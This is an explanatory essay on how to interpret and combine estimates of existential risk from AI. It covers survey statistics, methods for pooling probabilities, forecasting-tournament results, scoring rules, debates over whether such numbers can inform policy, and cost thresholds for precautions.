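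凤凰网 describes an interview with the Guardian in which Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% over the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's figure was not based on science or research. In October 2026, Hinton said that he wasn't making a prediction and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the risk to learning that a car has a 10% chance of overturning, which would stop anyone getting in.

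The period had also changed since September. A steady risk of 10% per decade adds up to 19% over two decades and 27% over three, so the two statements are consistent only for the shorter period, or if the risk falls with time. This matters little if "10%" means "too dangerous to ignore", but it does matter to anyone who compares Hinton's figure with estimates that other people calculated.

Anchoring may influence surveys too, because respondents may have seen earlier estimates. AI Impacts' invitations link to its previous surveys, although AI Impacts says the linked material doesn't emphasise extinction. Many researchers will also have seen figures such as "5%" or "10%" in the news.

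### Why 241 language models agree on 10%

Language models learn from human writing, including articles about these estimates. The 241 models that Kauk tested gave a median of 10%, even though they were told to use as many decimal places as they needed. Their estimates varied about a fifth as much as the human researchers' answers to the same question.

Agreement is good evidence only when the people who agree reached their conclusions separately. If 241 doctors make the same diagnosis after reading the same note in a patient's file, their agreement adds little to the note. Agreement among language models is much closer to this than to 241 independent diagnoses, because developers train the models on overlapping text and often use similar methods to shape their answers.

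The loss of information can be very large. If the errors of *n* estimates have an average correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates of the same quality. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but for models trained on so much of the same material, 0.5 may well be too low.

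Simple copying doesn't seem to explain some of the results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This may come from a better understanding of the danger, or from having absorbed more of the specialist literature on AI safety, whose authors give higher estimates than most researchers do. Kauk also found that newer models agreed with one another more closely without giving higher estimates, which could reflect better judgement or more shared training data.

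Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, though it widened the ranges they gave, mostly upwards. This is weak evidence that the models were repeating a familiar number, because extra reasoning would be more likely to change an estimate worked out from arguments about AI. But a model could also reach a stable answer by reasoning well the first time.

Kauk used one English prompt, so the study doesn't show how the models would respond to another format. Researchers could repeat it with the lightning example and "1 in X" answers. They could also train a model on text with every published estimate of AI risk removed. If that model still answered 10%, it would be harder to dismiss the figure as a repetition of those estimates.

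## How should estimates that differ by orders of magnitude be combined?

In 2023, the 1,321 answers to AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When estimates range over several orders of magnitude, the choice of summary statistic can change the headline figure by a factor of three, ten or more.

### Three summaries of the same five answers

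Suppose five people put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 13.2% and the median is 5%. To find the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

(1/9,999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 1/44

Odds of 1 to 44 are a probability of about 2.2%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. A newspaper could therefore report the group's view as about 1 in 8, 1 in 20 or 1 in 45 without misreporting anybody's answer.

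The table shows what happens when one person changes their mind.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.000001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% becomes exactly 0% | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% becomes 9% | 14.0% | 9% | 2.5% |
| 50% becomes 99.99% | 23.2% | 5% | 12.5% |

The mean depends mostly on the high answers. The person who said 50% contributes 10 of the 13.2 percentage points, while the person who said 0.01% could have given any smaller number without visibly changing the result. The median depends only on the middle answer, so the other answers can change without affecting it as long as they stay on the same side of it. The geometric mean of odds responds to proportional changes, so extreme answers at either end can move it a lot. Each time the person who said 0.01% cuts their answer tenfold, the group's odds are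 divided by about 1.6, so that person alone could bring them arbitrarily close to zero.

An answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, even if the other four are almost certain of catastrophe. If somebody else answers 100%, the result is undefined, because the calculation multiplies zero by infinity. Analysts can replace a zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. In the example, replacing zero with 0.1% gives 3.5%, while replacing it with 0.000001% gives 0.4%.

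### What the gap between the median and the mean means

The mean in the AI Impacts survey (16.2%) is about three times the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, so their average answer was at least 27%.

Sampling error is too small to explain this gap. Kauk reports a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. With 1,321 answers, that gives the mean a margin of error of only about 1.2 points.

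A headline based on the mean could say that AI researchers see a one in six chance of catastrophe, although most of them gave a lower figure. One based on the median could say that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against reading the 5% as the share of researchers who expect an extremely bad outcome.

A headline figure could not use the geometric mean of odds without editing the data, because the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. About one respondent in twenty answered 0%. Replacing all those zeros with one in a billion, instead of 0.1%, would halve the group's odds without any change in opinion.

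The median can also fail to reflect real changes in opinion. AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, but the median stayed at 5%. Those 9% contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the 2022 mean.

Answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament varied even more. Among people who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was about 37%. If these were the only two answers, their mean would be 18.5%, while their geometric mean of odds would give about 0.08%, more than 200 times lower.

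For the whole group, the top 5% of answers alone add at least 1.85 percentage points to the mean, nearly five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A headline figure based on the mean would therefore largely reflect the views of the most worried participants, while one based on the geometric mean of odds would depend heavily on whether the least worried wrote "one in a million" or "one in a billion".

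### When to average probabilities

Statisticians call the averaging of probabilities linear pooling. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that it is exactly right when the estimates apply to alternative cases and only one of them is real. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and 80% if she means the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

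Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to remain a tool people can control, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, or to become an agent they can't reliably control, with a 20% risk. Her overall probability of catastrophe should be the average of the two, 10.05%. The geometric mean of odds would give 1.6%, which contradicts her beliefs.

Linear pooling also keeps the probabilities of related events consistent. Suppose Ana gives extinction a 10% chance and disempowerment with survivors a 0.1% chance, while Ben gives the reverse. Both think there is a 10.1% chance of one or the other. Averaging their estimates gives 5.05% for each event, which also adds up to 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1% for each event and 2.1% for the two together, but 10.1% when applied directly to their estimates of the combined event.

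*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this objection with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. A commenter replied that one could rescale the results to add up to 100%. That solves the problem in this example, but it barely helps with Ana and Ben, whose total would rise from 2.1% to 2.3%. Rescaling also means the probability of one outcome can depend on whether anyone asked about the others.

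### When to average log odds

Averaging log odds, or logarithmic pooling, has a different kind of consistency, in that it gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the five people in the first example all learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.3% whether they revise their answers and then pool them or pool their old answers and then double the group's odds. With the mean of their probabilities, they would get 19.3% by revising first and 23.3% by pooling first.

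*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls this property "external Bayesianality" and describes logarithmic pooling as the most natural method that has it. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, only logarithmic pools whose weights add up to one have this property.

Supporters of the mean can reply that new evidence should also change each person's weight. The person who said 50% gave bad news a slightly higher probability than the person who said 0.01%, so she should get slightly more weight when it arrives. With that adjustment, the mean is 23.3% in either order. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the linear pool, unlike the logarithmic pool, keeps the probabilities of related events consistent, but suggests that such properties may not be decisive.

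Another argument for logarithmic pooling is that it takes account of strong evidence against a catastrophe. By Bayes' theorem, a person's log odds are their starting log odds plus an amount for each piece of evidence. As *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains, averaging log odds therefore averages the strength of people's evidence. If someone says 0.01% because she knows a very good reason not to worry, that reason has almost no effect on the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

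A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated well-calibrated experts who had each seen a different amount of the same evidence. Averaging their log odds worked better than averaging their probabilities, because the best-informed experts tended to give the most extreme forecasts. But extreme answers about AI may not come from the best-informed people. In Severin Field's survey of AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

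Logarithmic pooling has also done well in practice. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites tests on real forecasts by Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) and by Jaime Sevilla (2021), who recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default. Forecasting researchers sometimes also multiply the average log odds by a number greater than one, which Tammet and colleagues say improved scores in forecasting tournaments. This can correct for overly cautious forecasters. Doubling the average log odds in the five-person example would reduce the result from 2.2% to 0.05%, a serious mistake if the five people weren't too cautious.

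How much weight a method should give one unusual answer depends on why that person disagrees. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and another puts it at 10%. The mean is 1%, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying, while the geometric mean of odds gives about one in 20 million.

Now suppose ten people estimate the chance that within a year you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine say one in 100 million, based on the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 10%. The ten numbers are the same as before, but this time the mean is much closer to the truth. Both examples come from the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, and they show that no formula using only the numbers can give a good answer in both cases.

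Both kinds of average can be wrong when people have separate evidence. If two experts start at 50% and independently find evidence that lowers their estimates to 25%, their combined evidence justifies 10%, which is lower than either estimate. If they had started at 10% and each independently found evidence that raised their estimate to 25%, the combined evidence would justify 50%. The same pair of answers can support either conclusion, and surveys of AI risk don't usually ask people where they started. AI researchers have mostly heard the same arguments, so combining their answers as if each had independent evidence would count those arguments many times.

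### When to report the median

The median is usually the safest single figure for reporting what a group thinks. It requires no theory about why people disagree, and zeros cause no problem unless about half of the respondents give them. A few careless or eccentric answers also have little effect on it. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Raising the lowest answer to 1% would multiply the geometric mean of their odds by about 2.5, but wouldn't change the median if 1% was still in the lower half.

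This protection is also the median's main weakness as an estimate of the risk itself. If the people who answered 10% and 50% in the first example both changed their answers to 90%, the median would still be 5%, although two people in five would now expect a catastrophe. Publishing the 10th and 90th percentiles with the median would show such a change.

### One person's range of probabilities

A single person can be unsure between probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose Leila says that the risk is "about 1%, but it could be ten times higher or lower". She has several arguments, each of which would justify a different probability, and she doesn't know which is right. Because only one can be right, she should average the probabilities, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right.

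If she spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, she gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The middle of the scale is 1%, but her overall credence is

(10% − 0.1%) ÷ ln(10% ÷ 0.1%) = 9.9% ÷ 4.605 ≈ 2.15%.

Ten times higher and ten times lower don't cancel out, because going from 1% to 10% adds 9 percentage points, while going from 1% to 0.1% subtracts only 0.9. The upper half of Leila's range accounts for about 91% of her overall credence. If 0.1% and 10% were the only possibilities, her overall credence would be 1% only if she considered 0.1% ten times as likely as 10%.

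Leila can also truthfully say that the right figure is probably below 2%, since about 65% of her range lies there. Her credence is still higher than 2%, though a reader might infer from her statement that she would accept a bet at 2%.

The overall credence differs more from the midpoint of the range when the range is wider. The next table assumes a midpoint of 1% for every range and a person who spreads their belief evenly across it on a logarithmic scale.

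| Uncertainty either way | Range | Overall credence |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.33% to 3% | 1.21% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.1% to 10% | 2.15% |
| Factor of 30 | 0.033% to 30% | 4.41% |
| Factor of 100 | 0.01% to 100% | 10.86% |

The correction is small when the range is a factor of three either way. Someone who spread their belief this way around Ord's 10% would have an overall credence of about 12%. If 10% is already Ord's overall credence, it needs no correction. But someone who says "about 1%, give or take two orders of magnitude" may have an overall credence far above 1%.

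These calculations require a person to say how likely each part of the range is. Someone with an imprecise credence may be unwilling to do so, and then the range has no single average. Spreading belief evenly from 0.1% to 10% on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one would give an average of 5.05%, more than twice Leila's figure.

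## Is there evidence that the estimates are accurate?

There is very little evidence that the estimates are accurate. Researchers can't check them against a long record of outcomes, as they can with weather forecasts, because humanity can go extinct only once.

Waiting until 2100 would barely help us judge which estimates are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by then a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now put about 52% on the first and 48% on the second.

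Any evidence that the estimates are accurate has to be indirect, such as how often smaller disasters happen or how well the same people forecast other things.

### How many safe cases rule out a small risk?

Suppose some activity has the same unknown chance *p* of causing a catastrophe each time, and people have done it *n* times without one. If the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a value of *p* as ruled out if it would have produced the record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives this test satisfies

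(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It takes about 30 safe cases to rule out a risk of 10%, 300 to rule out 1% and 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

For AI, it isn't clear what should count as a case. If each of the roughly 70 years since AI research began counts as one, the absence of a catastrophe rules out only annual risks above about 4.2%. A steady risk of that size would still mean a 96% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The past years are also poor evidence about future ones, since early systems could not have caused a catastrophe. Ruling out a risk of 1% per century this way would take about 300 centuries with advanced AI and no catastrophe.

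The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about a forecaster. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 38 unrelated events and none of them happens, her record looks perfect. But even if each event had a 7% chance of happening, there would be a more than 5% chance that none of them did.

### Why a good score says little about rare events

Forecasting tournaments usually rank people by their Brier scores. If an event has a probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, her expected score is

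*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of two terms. The first comes from luck and can't be avoided. The second is the penalty for being wrong, which is the square of the difference between the estimate and the correct probability. If a forecaster says 1% when the correct probability is 0.1%, the penalty is 0.009², or about 0.00008. The penalty is the same for saying 50.9% when the correct probability is 50%, even though the 1% estimate is ten times too high.

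*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. That gap is hundreds of times the penalty for the tenfold error, so a forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk tenfold and still win a tournament by judging elections and wars well.

The log score is better at distinguishing small probabilities. Saying 1% when the right figure is 0.1% adds about 0.007 to the expected penalty, the same as saying 56% when the right figure is 50%. Saying 0.1% when the right figure is 1% adds about twice as much.

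In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) use two imaginary forecasters to show how hard it is to check forecasts of rare events. One knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The other does the same, but never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster score better.

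These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, and the rest wouldn't help distinguish between the forecasters. A tournament of only very unlikely events could therefore detect the difference with about 1,000 questions. That is far more than any study of existential risk has scored, but it may be feasible.

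### Forecasts over 25 years

Most research on forecasting covers short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. The year 2100 is about 90 times as far away as the events the superforecasters judged.

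In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report one of the few longer tests. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked where national borders would change. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022. Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than educated people from other fields did, but they had no such advantage on borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage to begin with.

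This is encouraging but weak evidence that long-range forecasting is possible. Tetlock and his co-authors list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses. They also deliberately chose events that were neither common nor very rare, with a 5% to 25% chance of happening over 25 years.

They then checked how much the result depended on luck by recalculating it for different outcomes. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single unlikely event can therefore decide which group looks more accurate, and forecasts of existential risk are all about unlikely events.

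### What the persuasion tournament's first results show

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct test, because its participants forecast both short-term events and human extinction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

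Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and one extending existing trends.

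The success of the no-change rule shows why accuracy on short-term questions is a poor guide to accuracy on existential risk. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also put the chance of human extinction at zero every year, and that forecast would be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests, and to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

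| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models led to all four results, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'.

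Experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters about AI because specialists expect faster progress in the technologies they study. That would also explain why experts were less accurate about climate technology. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was $7.50. Experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. If this explanation is right, the experts' accuracy about AI gives little reason to put more trust in their higher estimates of extinction risk.

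The organisers also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. They found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, so neither optimists nor pessimists can cite the tournament's scores as evidence for their view. The high estimates may still be better or worse than the low ones, because 38 questions may be too few to reveal a weak relationship. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

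### Experts have kept underestimating AI

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well AI would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. This result alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with many others.

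In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion in July. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

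In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses two explanations for the forecasters' errors. They may have made a single mistake about the speed of AI between 2022 and 2026, which affected their answers to every question about AI. Or their usual method may fail in this field. Good forecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works badly when progress follows a steep trend. Someone who began with a theory about how AI improves with more computing power would have done better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that AI experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress. Five years of errors in the same direction are hard to explain as bad luck, even if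 they share one cause.

### Capabilities are only part of the question

People who underestimate AI's abilities may also underestimate the danger, but better forecasts of those abilities wouldn't necessarily produce accurate estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The risk also depends on how likely AI with those abilities is to cause a catastrophe, and benchmark results are mainly evidence about the abilities themselves.

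In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone halfway between these, at 6%, would less than double her estimate if new benchmark results convinced her that progress will be rapid. The relative gap is larger for 2030, when the experts' figures are 0.08% and 1%.

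People who expect powerful AI can disagree greatly about the danger. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises were more confident than he was that dangerous systems would be feasible. But they put the overall risk lower because they expected people to contain the damage, an expectation that no benchmark tests.

Forecasters may also be better at predicting AI's effects than its abilities, or the reverse. Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though AI systems passed the tests much sooner than they had predicted. He doesn't suggest that this makes their estimates of catastrophe reliable. Slow effects on employment show that businesses take time to adopt a technology, but a catastrophe might not depend on widespread adoption.

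### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give no weight to any published probability of existential catastrophe from AI, though they accept that companies and academics may find such forecasts useful. They object that a government has to be able to justify its policies to the people those policies burden, and they see only three ways a forecaster could provide a justification.

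One way to support an estimate is to use past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

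A forecaster could instead use a well-tested theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how people lose control of AI systems.

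Even experts' forecasts of AI progress have had mixed success. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would match human abilities by estimating how much computing power this would take and when it would be available. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of her assumptions have held up but that her date, around the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. She didn't try to forecast whether people could control such an AI, which is a harder question.

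Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the persuasion tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to see on the report's chart. A forecaster with a good record could ask for trust without explaining her reasoning, but for the statistical reasons above, her record would be little evidence that a tiny probability was accurate.

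Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The log score may also push estimates up, because a forecaster who says 0% loses infinitely many points if the event happens. They conclude that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report a figure near the top of it.

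This last argument is weaker than it looks. Under the log score, forecasters do best to report their overall credence, which can be well above the middle of a wide range without being an exaggeration. They also wouldn't be penalized for a low estimate after human extinction, because nobody would be left to score it. The selection effects are plausible, but we can't use them to determine whether an estimate of 5% should be 4% or 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons to suspect underestimation too, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI.

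They also say that if they trusted either group in the tournament, it would be the superforecasters, because specialists tend to forecast worse. But in the tournament's later results, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the specialists did better on AI.

### Replies in defence of the numbers

Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a team of experts who say humans are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. They would presumably say the same about Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy, even though reaching Pluto would take luck and reaching Andromeda would take new laws of physics. Percentages would let them express the difference. If we object that "5%" claims too much knowledge, we should also object to "very unlikely".

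In his view, a probability doesn't describe how much someone knows. He argues that the probability of heads should be 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a figure can ask. He also argues that if Samotsvety, a successful team of forecasters, put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, an oil trader who used that number would do better in the long run than one who used 38%, so the number contains information.

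Narayanan and Kapoor cite Alexander's essay and say they largely agree with it. They accept that a probability of AI catastrophe is meaningful, but deny that anyone has shown the published figures to be reliable. The Samotsvety example can't settle this, because the team earned its reputation on questions with known answers.

Alexander argues that we do know something about the risk from AI. Most technologies don't destroy the world, so the starting estimate should be low, but AI is probably more dangerous than a harmless invention such as a new nutcracker. He adds that a person who knew nothing should say 50%. But that figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Someone who knew nothing and had to choose among the five outcomes in AI Impacts' survey would give each one 20%. Alexander's argument supports giving a number, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.1%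 and 10%.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman worked for Metaculus but was giving her own views. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of her post, probabilities make people accountable because others can check who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. She sees them as an addition to tools such as scenario planning. Such checks work well for forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of, but they don't test the existential estimates themselves.

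In the comments on the AI Snake Oil version of the essay, a reader named Aryeh Englander raised a different objection. If the probabilities are too uncertain to justify restrictions on AI, they are also too uncertain to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed that restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk, and that claim needs evidence too. They also sometimes use numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put an optimist at around 0.015%.

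Another reader supported the essay's conclusion by arguing that AI risk has no baseline against which to measure the effect of safety work. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce that risk. For AI, it's unclear what "the risk without safety work" would mean, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions.

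Better methods might make the estimates somewhat more trustworthy. Beard, Rowe and Fox judged the available methods by their rigour, their treatment of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources can use them, and their value for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but complained that existential risk researchers often rely on poor versions of a method when better ones exist. In a reply the same year, the risk analyst Seth Baum found that easier methods generally give worse results. The criticism of poor methods is fair for figures that someone makes up during an interview. It applies less to the persuasion tournament, whose participants spent months on their forecasts and still disagreed by orders of magnitude.

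### When does agreement among experts count as evidence?

If structural engineers agree that a bridge will stand, their agreement is informative because they would probably have said something else about a weak bridge. But if AI researchers' median answer would have been about 5% whether the best-supported figure was 0.1%, 5% or 30%, that answer doesn't help anyone choose among the three.

Tetlock and colleagues expect experts to turn their knowledge into accurate forecasts only if they get feedback on their accuracy, as engineers do when they find out which bridges fail. A machine-learning researcher quickly finds out whether a new training method works, but gets no such feedback on estimates of whether AI will destroy humanity. Philosophers can point out bad inferences in each other's arguments, but they get no feedback on the probabilities either. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that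 experts have a career incentive to exaggerate dangers that make their own knowledge seem important. This could affect people who work on AI safety, while people who work for AI companies may have reasons to play the dangers down.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy when the experts have learned from the same sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. That agreement is much stronger evidence if they drew on different kinds of knowledge than if they had all read the same news and published figures.

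There is often no consensus on existential risk itself to defer to. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

Machine-learning researchers' expertise probably helps with parts of the question. They know how training works and how often it produces unwanted behaviour, so their opinion on whether developers can make AI systems safe should count for a good deal. But they have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous system. Even within their own field, their 2054 forecast for a famous mathematical problem suggests they are poor at predicting when advances will come.

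Philosophers are good at finding gaps in arguments, as Thorstad did with the case for AI power-seeking, but finding a gap doesn't establish how probable the conclusion is. Four academic philosophers reviewed Carlsmith's report, and their highest overall probability estimate was 600,000 times their lowest.

Superforecasters have the best record of turning mixed evidence into probabilities, but they earned it on questions that had clear answers and closed within months or a few years. AI systems may soon make it possible to test longer forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. Some already forecast as well as the best humans, and Alexander describes a proposal to remove all knowledge of modern events from such a system and ask it what would happen next. Researchers could then score thousands of its forecasts about the following decades. These could include the thousand or so very unlikely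 events needed to distinguish a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% from a better one.

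## Which decisions can an order-of-magnitude estimate support?

A probability that nobody can check may still be good enough to settle a decision. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from AI at one in ten, and he thinks a sceptic who puts it at one in 100 may reach much the same practical conclusion, since either risk should be a global priority. He is right about cheap precautions, but a tenfold difference can reverse the decision on very expensive ones, or on whether to build advanced AI at all.

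### When a rough number is enough

Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose a precaution costs each person an amount C and removes a fraction *f* of the risk *p*, and each person values avoiding the catastrophe at V. The precaution is worth its cost if

*p* × *f* × V > C, or *p* > C ÷ (*f* × V).

If a precaution removes a tenth of the risk and costs $500 per person, and V is $10 million, the threshold is 0.05%. Someone who puts the risk at "about 10%, within a factor of three" has a range of 3% to 30%, which is at least 60 times the threshold. The sceptic's range of 0.3% to 3% is also well above it. Both should pay for the precaution, and a finer estimate wouldn't change either decision.

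If the same precaution costs $20,000, the threshold rises to 2%. The person at 10% should still pay, but the sceptic's range now includes the threshold, so she can't decide without a better estimate. At $100,000 the threshold is 10%. The sceptic should refuse, but the other person's range now includes the threshold. He could study the probability further or look for a better precaution. One that removed twice as much of the risk for the same money would halve the threshold.

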